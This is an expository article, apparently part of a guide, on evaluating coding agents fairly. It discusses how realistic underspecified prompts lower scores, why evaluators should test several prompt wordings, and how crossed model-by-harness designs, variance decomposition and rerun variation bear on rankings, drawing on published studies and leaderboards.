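*RealSWE* (Kim, Gwon and colleagues, 2026) examined 718 requests that developers had typed to coding agents. In 88% of them, the developer stated only the problem, sometimes with a minor detail such as a link. Only 7% of the task descriptions in SWE-bench Verified and the harder SWE-bench Pro are that bare. The rest usually include details such as how to reproduce a bug or what the program should do instead. The researchers wrote shorter, more casual versions of 381 benchmark tasks to match the real requests, and ran seven models in mini-SWE-agent three times on each version.

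| Model | Original description | Realistic request |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 53.9% | 45.9% |
| Qwen3.7 Plus | 50.1% | 43.5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 49.7% | 41.6% |
| MiMo V2.5 Pro | 49.1% | 44.0% |
| MiMo V2.5 | 48.4% | 40.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 42.1% | 36.7% |
| MiniMax M3 | 34.1% | 30.1% |

Every model did worse, by 6.4 points on average. MiMo V2.5 Pro rose from fourth place to second, passing two models that had been at most one point ahead. The other 19 of the 21 pairs of models kept their order, so Kendall's tau is 0.81. Kim and colleagues report that the gap between MiMo V2.5 Pro and Qwen3.7 Plus shifted by a significant 3.7 points, but the averages in their table imply a shift of only 1.5. With either figure, the change could affect which model a buyer chooses, since MiMo cost about 6.5 cents per task and Qwen about 16.

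To find out what caused the drop, Kim and colleagues ran four of the models on further versions of the tasks. They first rewrote the full descriptions in a casual style without removing any information. Across the four models, the change in pass rate on bug fixes ranged from −1.6 to +0.9 points and averaged zero. On requests for new features, the pass rate fell by an average of 1.8 points. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. The models' ranking stayed the same on bug fixes. On feature requests, only two models swapped places, and their scores had been 0.2 points apart.

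They then removed one kind of information at a time. For bug fixes, removing the miscellaneous details, the description of the user's system and the steps to reproduce the bug lowered scores by only 1.8 points in total. Then removing the description of the program's correct behavior lowered scores by another 8.0 points, and the drop was significant for all four models. For feature requests, removing the reason for wanting the feature lowered scores by 3.4 points on average.

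A model can't always recover this information from the code. Suppose a developer reports that a program crashes when the input is empty. The correct fix might be to return an empty result or show an error message, and the tests probably accept only one of them. An agent that guesses wrong fails the task even if its fix stops the crash. Models may guess differently, or differ in how well they find clues in the rest of the project, so missing information can change their rankings as well as their scores.

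In *Programmable Distributions of Semantics-Preserving Variants for Evaluating Code Agents*, Mahmud, Gupta and colleagues (2026) changed the code but not the bug report. Their software rewrote parts of each repository without changing what the program did, for example by swapping the two branches of a condition, renaming a variable or adding code that never runs. They tested four models in mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode on 54 tasks from the same two benchmarks. Each agent attempted every task 20 times on the original code and once on each of 20 rewritten versions.

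Pass rates dropped in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, harness and benchmark, and six of the drops were statistically significant. The average drop ranged from 1.25 points for mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Verified to 3.65 for OpenCode on SWE-bench Pro, compared with 6.4 points in RealSWE. The largest drop for any one agent was 6.7 points, for Claude Opus 4.5 in mini-SWE-agent on SWE-bench Pro. Three tasks accounted for about two-thirds of that drop.

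Scores probably dropped less with the rewritten repositories because the agents still had all the information they needed, whereas the realistic requests left out facts that determined the right answer. The rewritten code was harder to read, but the program was the same and the bug report still described the same problem. A capable agent could make up for the awkward code with more work, and the cost per task usually rose, by up to 23% on SWE-bench Verified. Comparing the studies can't prove this explanation, because they used different models and changed different parts of the input. The casual rewrites in RealSWE are a cleaner test because the models, harness and tasks stayed the same, and those rewrites also had little effect.

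Rewriting can still do harm if it adds something misleading. Some of the changes put words from the bug report into unused code, which misled Opus when it searched for one of them. A shared prompt could do similar harm by mentioning an irrelevant file or function.

A complete prompt therefore matters more to an evaluator than a polished one. The prompt should describe a successful result, and every agent should get the same facts. The ScarfBench reversal described earlier, in which migration guides moved Gemini CLI from last place to first, also involved a change in information. If two agents change places because one prompt includes a useful fact that the other omits, the evaluator has learned how they cope without that fact. That is useful if real users often leave it out, but it's a different question from which agent is better with a full description.

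### Scoring several wordings

Even a complete prompt can be written in many ways, and an evaluator who tests only one can't tell whether it is typical. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen (2026), in *One prompt is not enough*, tested six embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers so that software can search or sort it. They used about 40 short prompts for each of 11 tasks. One model, bge-large, rose from fifth place to third when it used its best prompts and the others kept their defaults. Any of the six could come first if it used its best prompts and the others used their worst.

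That last case is an upper limit on what someone could do by choosing all the prompts, and embedding models aren't coding agents. In a milder case, a developer may try several prompts and, without any bad intent, report the one that worked best. For most of the models, the published scores tended to be above the median score Kostiuk and Enevoldsen got with their own prompts.

The remedy they recommend is to test several prompts and report how the scores vary. For coding agents, an evaluator might use five versions of the shared task prompt. Suppose three agents get these pass rates:

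| Invented agent | Wording 1 | Wording 2 | Wording 3 | Wording 4 | Wording 5 | Mean | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 64% | 61% | 65% | 62% | 63% | 63% | 61–65% |
| B | 61% | 63% | 60% | 61% | 60% | 61% | 60–63% |
| C | 52% | 50% | 55% | 47% | 56% | 52% | 47–56% |

The evaluator should report each agent's mean and range, and how often the ranking holds. A beats B with four of the five wordings, by an average of 2 points, and both beat C every time. An evaluator who had used only wording 2 would have put B first. C's wide range is also useful to a buyer, because it suggests that C's users will have to phrase requests more carefully.

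With only five wordings, if two agents were equally good, one or the other would still win on all five about one time in 16. Winning all five by small margins is therefore only moderate evidence that an agent is better. C trailed by at least 4 points each time, which is more convincing.

All versions of the prompt must contain the same facts, because otherwise a difference in scores could come from the information rather than the wording. Kostiuk and Enevoldsen had three language models write the prompts, removed near-duplicates and checked the rest by hand. An evaluator of coding agents could do the same with models that aren't in the comparison. Swapping synonyms is probably not enough, since the casual rewrites in RealSWE had little effect and the request for step-by-step reasoning had a large one. Some versions should include advice on how to work, such as reproducing the bug first, and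 others should leave the method to the agent. The evaluator should choose the versions before seeing any scores and report the results for all of them, including those on which a favoured agent scores poorly.

An evaluator who had planned to run one prompt five times can test five wordings without adding runs by running each once. Mahmud and colleagues did this with their rewritten repositories, using a fresh version for every run, because it gives the most precise estimate of the average for a fixed number of runs. But the scores then vary with both wording and chance. To separate the two effects, the evaluator also has to run at least one wording several times, as Mahmud and colleagues did with the original code.

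The average score across prompts is most useful when an agent's users will all write their own. An evaluator who knows how those users write can give some prompts more weight than others. Kim and colleagues, for example, matched their mix of bare and slightly fuller requests to the proportions they found among real developers. An application team that will use one prompt for months needs the score with that prompt.

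## Separating the effect of the model from that of the harness

Published comparisons of coding agents often test model A in its maker's harness against model B in another maker's. The two scores can't show which model is better, however carefully the evaluator chose the prompts, though many readers assume they do.

Suppose product A passes 70% of the tasks and product B passes 64%. The table shows two ways this could have happened, with the score each model would have got in the other's harness.

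| | If model A is better: in harness A | in harness B | If only harness A is better: in harness A | in harness B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 68% | 70% | 58% |
| Model B | 66% | 64% | 76% | 64% |

On the left, model A beats model B by 4 points in either harness. On the right, model B beats model A by 6 points in either harness, and product A wins only because its harness adds 12 points more than product B's. Both halves contain the observed 70% and 64%. More tasks or reruns would make those two scores more precise, but the scores alone can't show which half is true. To find out, the evaluator has to run the missing combinations, so that every model runs in every harness. This is called a crossed design.

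### Splitting a score into its parts

With a crossed design, an evaluator can divide each score as follows:

score = mean + model effect + harness effect + interaction + run variation

*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) defines each part. The mean is the average of all the scores. A model's effect is its average across all harnesses minus the mean, and a harness's effect is its average across all models minus the mean. The interaction is the average for a model-harness pair minus the sum of the mean and the two effects. Run variation is a single run's score minus its pair's average.

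The gap between the two products therefore has three parts besides run variation: the difference between the models, the difference between the harnesses, and the difference between the two model-harness interactions. Two scores give only one gap, which isn't enough to determine the three parts separately.

The evaluator needs to run at least some model-harness pairs more than once. With only one run per pair, the evaluator can't separate the interaction between model and harness from run-to-run variation, because both are in what remains after subtracting the separate effects of the model and the harness.

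### A table without interaction and a table full of it

Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL) runs the same models in more than one harness. Its page *SWE-bench Verified Mini* gives results on 50 tasks picked at random from SWE-bench Verified. These are the scores of two models in SWE-Agent and in HAL's own general-purpose harness:

| | SWE-Agent | HAL Generalist | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
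| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68% | 34% | 51% |
| GPT-5, medium effort | 46% | 12% | 29% |
| Average | 57% | 23% | 40% |

The overall mean is 40%. Sonnet averages 51%, so its effect is 51 − 40 = +11 points, and GPT-5's is −11. SWE-Agent averages 57%, so its effect is 57 − 40 = +17 points, and HAL Generalist's is −17. Adding the effects to the mean predicts 40 + 11 + 17 = 68% for Sonnet in SWE-Agent, which matches its score exactly. The other three predictions also match, so the interaction is zero. Both models scored 34 points lower in HAL Generalist than in SWE-Agent, and Sonnet led GPT-5 by 22 points in each harness.

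The difference between the two models' losses is exactly zero partly by luck. Each score comes from one run on 50 tasks, so a single task is worth 2 points, and the difference has a margin of error of about 25 points if we treat the four scores as independent. The zero also depends on measuring the losses in percentage points. Sonnet's odds of passing a task fell to about a quarter of their previous value and GPT-5's to about a sixth, so there is some interaction when performance is measured in odds. A change in which model leads would show up on any scale.

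In HAL's table, the ranking of two models changes with the harness. OpenAI's o4-mini, at low effort, scored 54% in SWE-Agent and 6% in HAL Generalist. It was 8 points ahead of GPT-5 in SWE-Agent and 6 points behind in HAL Generalist, though these gaps are only four tasks and three tasks.

The interaction is much larger in *ANCHOR* (Zhu, Lei and colleagues, 2026). Its benchmark gives agents 358 programming tasks with detailed requirements, such as reproducing a bug before fixing it or leaving certain files alone. The paper tests nine models in both OpenCode and Cline, another open-source harness. The scores below are shares of checklist items that the agents satisfied, not pass rates.

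| | OpenCode | Cline | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-Mini | 58.5% | 30.8% | −27.7 points |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.5% | 49.0% | +10.5 points |

The mean is 44.2%. The models' effects are only +0.45 points for GPT-5.4-Mini and −0.45 for DeepSeek, while the harnesses' effects are +4.3 for OpenCode and −4.3 for Cline. Adding these effects to the mean gives 48.95% for GPT-5.4-Mini in OpenCode, which is 9.55 points below its actual score. The interaction is therefore +9.55 points for GPT-5.4-Mini in OpenCode and DeepSeek in Cline, and −9.55 for the other two combinations. GPT-5.4-Mini leads by 20 points in OpenCode and trails by 18 in Cline, so the models' nearly equal averages don't show how differently they follow requirements within each harness.

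The models' pass rates changed much less. With the requirements in the prompt, GPT-5.4-Mini's pass rate was 8.3 points lower in Cline and DeepSeek's was 0.3 points higher. Without the requirements, GPT-5.4-Mini's was again lower in Cline, by 8.1 points. Zhu and colleagues did not repeat either set of runs or test the differences for significance, but a similar drop in both sets is probably not just chance. These two models are extreme cases. For the median model of the nine, checklist scores differed by 5 points between the harnesses.

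### What cancels in a ranking

When two models run in the same harness, its effect is part of both scores and disappears when we subtract one from the other:

A's lead in harness h = (A's model effect − B's model effect) + (A's interaction with h − B's interaction with h)

A harness that lowers every model's score by 34 points doesn't change their ranking. An interaction between model and harness doesn't cancel out when models are compared, because it differs for each model. The ranking reverses under the same condition as with tuned prompts, with the gain from a better harness in place of the gain from tuning.

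More tasks don't remove the interaction either. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, work out how well a benchmark can rank models whose advantages are supposed to hold across harnesses. They use a measure of reliability from 0 to 1. If the number of tasks is unlimited, it is

reliability = V(model) / [V(model) + V(interaction) / H]

where V is the variance of each effect, which measures how widely it is spread, and H is the number of harnesses. Suppose V(model) is 4 and V(interaction) is 1. One harness gives a reliability of 4/5, or 0.80, even with infinitely many tasks. Four harnesses raise it to 4/4.25, or 0.94. The harness effect itself is missing from the formula because it moves every model equally.

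On HAL's nine benchmarks, Hardy and colleagues estimate a reliability between 0.935 and 0.994 for ranking configurations, where the interaction between model and harness counts as part of the result, but only between 0.148 and 0.841 for ranking models. Even unlimited tasks would raise the reliability for models by at most about 0.10. These estimates are rough because HAL used only two or three harnesses per benchmark. Still, an evaluator who wants to rank models and can afford more runs would often do better to add a second harness than to double the number of tasks.

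### How the shares depend on what goes into the table

When every model has run in every harness, an evaluator can also calculate how much of the variation in scores comes from each part. The evaluator squares the model effect for each run, adds up the squares over all the runs, and does the same for the other parts. Dividing each of the four sums by their total gives each part's share of the variation.

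Wang and colleagues ran each pairing of five open models and five harnesses three times on 107 medical tasks. Two smaller coding studies each crossed three models with three harnesses. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, with two runs per pair. *Benchmarking Coding Agents for System-Level Performance Optimization* (Zhang, Guan and colleagues, 2026) used 65 tasks that required agents to speed up slow software made of many connected services, with three runs per pair. The shares given below for the coding studies are calculated from their published averages, so the interaction share also includes some variation between runs.

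| Study | Model | Harness | Interaction | Run variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues, medical tasks | 58% | 12% | 12% | 18% |
| Zhang, Xu and colleagues, bug fixes and similar tasks | 3% | 88% | 9% | not separate |
| Zhang, Guan and colleagues, slow software | 79% | 6% | 15% | not separate |

The two coding studies compared very different sets of models and harnesses, which helps explain why their results seem to contradict each other. Zhang, Xu and colleagues chose three models, GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and GLM-5.1, because they were close together on a public leaderboard. Their harnesses ranged from a bare loop with no retries to one that checked its own work and could return to an earlier state. When the models are similar and the harnesses are not, the harness will naturally account for a large share of the variation in results. Zhang, Guan and colleagues compared three finished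 harnesses, OpenCode, OpenHands and Claude Code, and one of their models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, was clearly weaker than the others. They found significant differences between models but none between harnesses.

How much the harness matters depends partly on which models are compared. For someone choosing among a few leading models, the model will probably explain less of the difference in scores than it would in a study that includes both weak and strong models.

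Shares also don't show how often the ranking changes. Zhang, Xu and colleagues compared each of the three pairs of models across each of the three pairs of harnesses, and the order reversed in six of the nine comparisons. Several of these reversals depend on a gap of half a point, which is one attempt out of 200. Kimi, for example, trailed GLM by 52.0% to 52.5% in the bare harness. A larger reversal involved GPT-5.4, which led GLM by 2.5 points in the bare harness and trailed it by 2 in the most elaborate one.

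They recommend running each of two models in each of two harnesses as the smallest valid design, with the same tasks, environment, scoring and stopping rules throughout. This can reveal an interaction between those models and harnesses, but can't show whether the interaction is typical.

A larger comparison doesn't need to include every pair of model and harness. With six models and four harnesses, there are 24 pairs, but an evaluator could run only 12 by testing all six models in one reference harness and two of them in each of the other three. Those two models let the evaluator estimate each harness's effect relative to the reference and check whether it changed both models' scores by the same amount. If the changes differ a lot, the evaluator needs to run more pairs.

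### Estimates from a mostly empty table

Public leaderboards contain far more runs than any of these experiments, but they lack most combinations of model and harness, because teams submit whatever pair they have built. *Model or Scaffold?* (Bulut, 2026) analysed 166 submissions to SWE-bench Verified, covering 111 models and 65 harnesses. In these submissions, 93 models appear in only one harness, and 39 harnesses appear with only one model.

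Bulut used a method from educational testing, in which each configuration has an ability and each task has a difficulty. The ability is the sum of a model part, a harness part and a part for the particular pair. He then estimated how much of the variance in ability comes from each:

| Data | Model | Harness | Pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, all 166 runs | 53% | 38% | 9% |
| SWE-bench Verified, 35 runs where models and harnesses cross | 81% | 14% | 5% |
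| Terminal-Bench 2.0, all 143 runs | 88% | 8% | 4% |

The 38% for harnesses is hard to trust. When a submission's model and harness appear in no other submission, the data show how well the pair performs but not how much each contributes. The statistical method can still divide the credit because it assumes that model, harness and pair effects are independent and that each follows a bell curve. Under these assumptions, the best estimate splits the pair's advantage over the average in the same proportions as the overall variance: 53% to the model, 38% to the harness and 9% to the pair. The harness's share therefore rests on an assumption about harnesses in general rather than on evidence about that harness.

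The assumption that model and harness effects are independent is also doubtful. If the teams that build the best harnesses tend to choose the best models, the two effects are correlated, and the method may attribute part of one effect to the other. Bulut points out that none of the effects can be read as causal, since teams choose models and harnesses together.

To get a better estimate, he repeatedly removed runs whose model appeared in only one harness or whose harness appeared with only one model, until no such runs remained. This left 10 models and 10 harnesses and raised the model's share to 81%. With so little data, both shares are still imprecise, with intervals of 54% to 93% for models and 2% to 39% for harnesses.

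Terminal-Bench 2.0 gives firmer estimates because more than half of its 55 models appear in several harnesses and most runs include five attempts per task. Its intervals are 82% to 93% for models and 4% to 14% for harnesses. Bulut also estimated the abilities of 25 models without using any runs from Terminus 2, the benchmark's reference harness, and these estimates had a correlation of 0.95 with the models' results in Terminus 2. Model rankings on this benchmark are therefore fairly similar across harnesses, at least when the models range from weak to strong.

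The pair's share of the variance includes run variation as well as interaction, along with any differences between submissions listed under the same names, such as a newer harness version or more attempts. A few bad records can also distort it. Two submissions had files that contradicted their reported scores. One reported a score of 69.6%, but its files marked every task as failed. Including those two submissions would have made the pair variance more than five times as large.

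*Coding Agents Have Converged* used a simpler method on the same leaderboard. It fitted scores as the sum of a model effect and a harness effect, without an interaction, using 20 pairs made from 7 models and 10 harnesses. The fit explained 98.9% of the variance, but this is weak evidence that the effects simply add up. The formula has 16 adjustable numbers (one mean, six for the models and nine for the harnesses) for only 20 scores, so it would explain about 79% of the variance on average even if the scores were completely random.

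The same study tested for an interaction between harness and model wherever two harnesses had both run the same two models. Six of the nine tests were significant after correction for multiple testing. For example, EPAM's harness did better than Agentless with Claude 3.5 Sonnet but worse with GPT-4o, and the difference between the two harnesses changed by 15.1 points from one model to the other. The tests don't account for run variation, and some large changes don't show in the names of the harness and model. Three submissions listing EPAM's harness with Claude 3.5 Sonnet passed 198, 277 and 314 of the 500 tasks.

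Bulut also rejects a purely additive formula on both benchmarks, so both analyses find that models and harnesses interact. They differ on the size of the harness effects. *Coding Agents Have Converged* found that harness effects spanned 37.6 points and model effects 47.9, while Bulut estimates that models account for most of the variance in crossed runs. Part of the reason may be that a formula without a term for the model-harness pair assigns the interaction to its other terms. When Bulut dropped that term, the harness share of the variance in crossed runs rose from 14% to 19%.

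For someone comparing models, it matters more that their order seldom reversed between harnesses, even though the best harness often depended on the model. Among pairs of models that had run in the same two harnesses, Bulut found 2 reversals in 15 comparisons, both between models with similar scores. His method can also predict how a model would score in a harness nobody has run it in, using other results for that model and that harness. The predictions were off by an average of 7.4 points on SWE-bench Verified and 4.1 on Terminal-Bench, which is accurate enough to pick candidates but not to rank close competitors.

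### Vendor harnesses against general ones

If makers fit their harnesses to their own models, a general harness might understate what those models can do. In February 2026, METR tested this with Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. It measured each model's time horizon, which is roughly the length of task, in human working time, that the model can complete in 50% of attempts.

METR normally uses two general harnesses, ReAct and Triframe. In ReAct, the model acts, sees the result and repeats. Before each action in Triframe, an advisor suggests a strategy, several copies of the model propose actions, and other copies rate the proposals. The harness carries out only the highest-rated action. METR had already measured Opus 4.5 in ReAct and GPT-5 in Triframe. It then ran Opus in Claude Code and GPT-5 in Codex, both of which have much more elaborate system prompts.

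To estimate the uncertainty, METR used a bootstrap, which draws many new samples at random from the existing results and recalculates the time horizon for each. Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, close to the 50% expected if neither were better. Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%, so Triframe was probably a little better, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. Earlier experiments, such as one with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in Claude Code, had not shown major improvements either.

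METR tried to be fair to the vendor harnesses. It gave each model the same token budget in both harnesses, 8 million for Opus and 16 million for GPT-5. METR raised the budget to 32 million when it seemed that Claude Code might need more, but the preliminary result barely changed. It also read transcripts of tasks on which the vendor harnesses did much worse, found that the scoring had rejected some correct answers because of extra spaces or line breaks, and rescored those runs.

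The comparison had other problems. METR's software for running Codex and Claude Code was still rough, and the researcher thought that extra prompting not to give up early might have helped moderately. METR also did not test GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 that might work much better in Codex. Both products are designed for a user who checks in regularly, but METR ran them without one. GPT-5 in Codex often ended by offering to do more, with no user there to reply. In one run, Opus in Claude Code identified its solution as poor only at the last step of its plan, then submitted it anyway.

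The test was also not a crossed design, since neither model ran in the other's vendor harness. In addition, METR had preliminary results suggesting that Opus does better in ReAct than in Triframe, and that GPT-5 does better in Triframe. If so, each vendor harness was compared with the general harness that suited its model better, and might have looked stronger if compared with the other general harness.

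An experiment by the HAL team gave the opposite result for the same model and harness. *CORE-Bench is solved (using Opus 4.5 with Claude Code)* describes a benchmark in which agents must reproduce the results of scientific papers from their code and data. Opus 4.5 scored 42% in CORE-Agent, HAL's standard harness for this benchmark, and 78% in Claude Code. Other Claude models changed by very different amounts:

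| Model | Change from CORE-Agent to Claude Code |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | +36 points |
| Sonnet 4.5 | +18 points |
| Sonnet 4 | +14 points |
| Opus 4.1 | almost −10 points |

The older Opus 4.1 scored 51% in the CORE-Agent harness, ahead of Opus 4.5 at 42%, but it trailed Opus 4.5 by more than 30 points in Claude Code. A leaderboard that used only CORE-Agent would have made the newer model look worse.

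These results don't contradict METR's, because the tasks were different and the vendor harness was compared with a different harness. CORE-Agent included detailed instructions that had worked well for weaker models, and the HAL team thinks those instructions may have held back a stronger one. A vendor harness can have a large advantage over one general harness and none over another, so an evaluator who wants to know whether a model is being held back should test it with at least two general harnesses.

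### Starace's three harnesses

Starace crossed models and harnesses more completely, using five models and three harnesses. He published his hypotheses and methods before collecting the data, which makes it harder to select only the striking results afterwards. The tasks came from GAIA, a benchmark for general assistants that involves web browsing, reading files and multi-step reasoning, so the results may not apply to coding.

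The first harness was a ReAct loop. The second divided the work among a planner, an actor and a rater. In the third, the model wrote a plan without tools, then carried it out in a fresh conversation. Each model attempted each of 139 questions three times in each harness.

The largest gap between harnesses was 28 points, for Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder questions. It scored 84% with the planner, actor and rater and 56% in ReAct. These figures leave out runs affected by a fault in the connection to Anthropic's models. If those runs count as failures, the gap is 14 points. The fault mainly affected the two harnesses with planners, so counting the runs as failures understates how well those harnesses performed. But leaving them out could make the harnesses look too good if those questions were unusually hard.

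The interaction was highly statistically significant with or without the faulty runs. Starace had predicted that the choice of harness would matter less for more capable models. This was true of the Claude models on the easier questions once he excluded the faulty runs, but not on the harder questions. There, Opus, the most capable of the three, had the largest gap, while GPT-5.5's was only 6 points.

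The harnesses also differed in their tools, although the published plan had called for identical ones. ReAct had an interactive web browser and no text editor, while the others had web search and an editor. The 28-point difference therefore reflects both the loop and the tools. Only the two harnesses with planners had the same tools, and Opus did about equally well in both. The choice between those two still mattered for some models. On the harder questions, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 86.0% with the plan-first harness, which makes a plan and then carries it out, and 75.2% with the one that uses a planner, actor and rater. Claude Haiku 4.5 had its worst score on the easier questions, 22.6%, with the plan-first harness.

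An evaluator could have avoided this confound by checking the actual list of tools in each harness before the first run.

### Models trained for one harness

An interaction between model and harness can come from the model's training as well as the harness's design. A developer can train its model on transcripts from its own harness, which include that harness's tool names, editing format and reminders. The model may then perform better in that harness and worse in others. The editing formats that Heule and Katz describe are one example.

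With two makers and two harnesses, an evaluator can measure the combined home advantage:

home advantage = (A in harness A + B in harness B) − (A in harness B + B in harness A)

The home advantage is the sum of two models' scores in their own makers' harnesses minus the sum of their scores in each other's. The model and harness effects cancel in this difference, leaving only interaction and run variation. If model A scores 70% in its own harness and 60% in B's, and model B scores 64% in its own and 62% in A's, the home advantage is 134 − 122 = 12 points. This figure doesn't show which maker's pair is responsible, or whether the maker trained the model for the harness or fitted the harness to the model.

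The HAL team suggests that tuning to Claude Code may explain why Opus 4.5 improved so much there. The other models' scores only partly support this. If training of the 4.5 generation were the main cause, Sonnet 4.5 should have gained much more than Sonnet 4, but it gained only 4 points more. Removing the detailed instructions from CORE-Agent would test the team's other explanation, that those old instructions hold Opus 4.5 back. If Opus 4.5 then nearly matched its score in Claude Code, the instructions would be the more likely cause. Testing the models in a new harness that neither maker could have used in training would also help.

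A maker's own harness isn't always the best one for its model. Wang and colleagues ran OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-120B in both Codex, OpenAI's own harness, and Anthropic's Claude Code. It did better in Claude Code on all four kinds of medical task. On web browser tasks, it passed 26% in Claude Code and none in Codex. This model may have had less training for Codex than OpenAI's commercial models, so those may still do better in Codex than in other harnesses.

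To measure how well a model works in harnesses it hasn't been trained for, a researcher should average its scores across several of them and separately report its score in the harness it was trained for.

### When a harness accepts only one maker's models

Testing every model in every harness is impossible if a vendor's harness won't run other companies' models, but this restriction is less common than one might expect. Wang and colleagues ran five open models in both Codex and Claude Code, using settings that let users connect another model provider. Zhang, Guan and colleagues ran models from three Chinese companies in Claude Code, where Qwen3.7-Max scored slightly higher than it did in the two open-source harnesses.

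Such a connection can itself create an interaction between model and harness if it mistranslates tool calls or drops part of the model's output. GPT-OSS-120B scored zero in Codex, but its runs there used only about 0.1 million tokens each, compared with 4.1 million in Claude Code, so they evidently ended early. The evaluator should read the transcripts of such runs before deciding that the model and harness don't suit each other. The report should also name any connection that the vendor doesn't support.

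If the harness really is closed, the evaluator can add a common harness that accepts both models, such as mini-SWE-agent, and run four configurations. Suppose they get these pass rates:

| Invented model | Common harness | Its maker's harness | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 10 points |
| B | 61% | 64% | 3 points |

The lead of product A is then

lead in the common harness + A's gain − B's gain = −1 + 10 − 3 = 6 points

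Product A leads by 6 points, although its model scores one point below model B in the common harness. A's harness may be better in general, in which case it would also have helped model B, or it may suit model A in particular. The runs in this table can't show which, because none of them used model B in A's harness.

The evaluator can get a hint by running several models from A's maker in both harnesses. If all of them gain about 10 points in A's harness, it may be good in general, though the maker could have trained all of them for it. If the gains vary as much as those of the Claude models on CORE-Bench, one model's gain is weak evidence of how much the harness would help another maker's model. The evaluator can still say which product scored higher and which model did better in the common harness, but should report these as separate results.

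## Telling a difference from run-to-run variation

Many of the gaps between agents described so far came from one run of each. Before attributing such a gap to the prompt, harness or model, an evaluator needs to know how much the score changes when all three stay the same. Rerunning the same configuration on the same tasks measures this. Some tasks will flip, meaning the agent passes them in one run and fails them in the other. A new prompt or harness has shown an effect only if it changes the score by more than a rerun plausibly would.

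### Why an unchanged agent scores differently

A language model usually picks each token partly at random. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is, and at temperature 0 the model should always pick the most probable token. Runs still differ at temperature 0 because servers process many requests together and spread the arithmetic over many processors. This causes tiny rounding differences, which can change which token the model picks when two are almost equally probable.

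One different token can change the rest of a coding agent's run. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) compares two runs in which Qwen3-32B had to add a method to Django's Paginator class. Both ran at temperature 0, and their first 93 tokens were identical. Then one continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". The first run searched a single file, put the method in the wrong place and failed, while the second searched the whole folder, looked at more of the code and passed.

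Researchers ran three models in two harnesses at two temperatures, with ten runs of each combination on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The best and worst of the ten runs differed by 2.2 to 6.0 points, depending on the combination. The standard deviation between runs was typically 1.5 points, and it was never lower at temperature 0 than at the usual temperature. Both harnesses kept the full conversation, so these figures don't show whether compaction adds more variation.

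Time limits can add to the variation, because a slow run may fail where a faster one would have passed. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026), agents had 5 to 20 minutes to solve scientific tasks. In 42% of configurations, some of the five runs finished and others did not. The Terminal-Bench team reset its time, processor and memory limits for version 4.0 and reports fewer timeouts and less measurement noise.

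Results on individual tasks vary far more between runs than total scores do, because changes from pass to fail and from fail to pass mostly cancel out. In *SWE-agent* (2024), six runs with GPT-4 all scored between 17.3% and 18.7%, yet the agent passed 32.7% of the tasks at least once. One agent in Bjarnason and colleagues' study passed 34.4% of tasks in an average run. Over five attempts, it passed 52.9% at least once but only 15.5% every time.

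### Three harnesses compared with a rerun

Liu and Han tested whether changing the harness affects results more than running the same harness again. They divided SWE-bench Verified into the 45 tasks that human annotators had rated hardest and 447 others, of which they could score 445. Seven models attempted the hard tasks in Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode, and four of them also attempted the larger set. These are the numbers of hard tasks passed, with reruns after the comma:

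| Model | OpenCode | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 38 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27, 27 | 21, 20 | 24, 23 |
| HY4-Preview | 21, 24 | 26, 24 | 23, 24 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 19 | 22 | 21, 23 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 18, 18 | 20, 18 | 22, 19 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 17, 14 (of 44) | 17, 18 | 19 (of 43), 20 |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 11, 11 | 15, 13 | 11, 10 |

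No harness was best for every model. With HY4-Preview, mini-SWE-agent passed five more tasks than OpenCode in the first run, a difference of 11 points. In the second run, each of the three harnesses passed 24 tasks.

On the hard tasks, the median share of outcomes that changed was 13% after a rerun, 13% after a change of harness, and 26% after a change of model. The agents also edited much the same files after a change of harness as after a rerun, but somewhat different files after a change of model.

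The harness may still have an effect when flip rates are equal. If 12 tasks flip between two runs, the flip rate is the same whether they split six and six or nine and three in favour of one harness. Liu and Han therefore checked whether the same harness passed the same tasks each time. Using the two Qwen models, they found 12 cases in which only one of two harnesses passed a task in each run. The same harness passed both times in five cases, and the other harness passed the second time in seven, about what chance would produce.

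The larger set gives stronger evidence because it can put a limit on the size of a difference. Across four models and three pairs of harnesses, eight of the twelve differences had a 90% confidence interval entirely within 5 points of zero. Averaged over the four models, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by 0.2 points, with an interval from −0.9 to 1.2. These intervals are much more informative than a finding of no significant difference, which could just mean that there were too few tasks.

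There were two clear exceptions, in opposite directions. With Qwen3.8-27B on the larger set, OpenCode trailed the other two harnesses by 8 to 9 points. In 34 attempts, the model's last response hit OpenCode's length limit, and 33 of these attempts failed. Claude Code hit its limit in 52 attempts, but it nearly always prompted the model to continue. When Liu and Han raised OpenCode's limit on the affected tasks, passes rose from 86 to 99 out of 146 (p = 0.076), which suggests the limit caused part of the deficit.

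With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash on the hard tasks, OpenCode led mini-SWE-agent by 14 points over two runs. This lead probably overstates the real difference somewhat, because it is the largest of 21 differences on that set, and OpenCode led by less than 2 points with the same model on the larger set. Still, both exceptions fit the interaction between model and harness described earlier, and an average over models would have hidden them.

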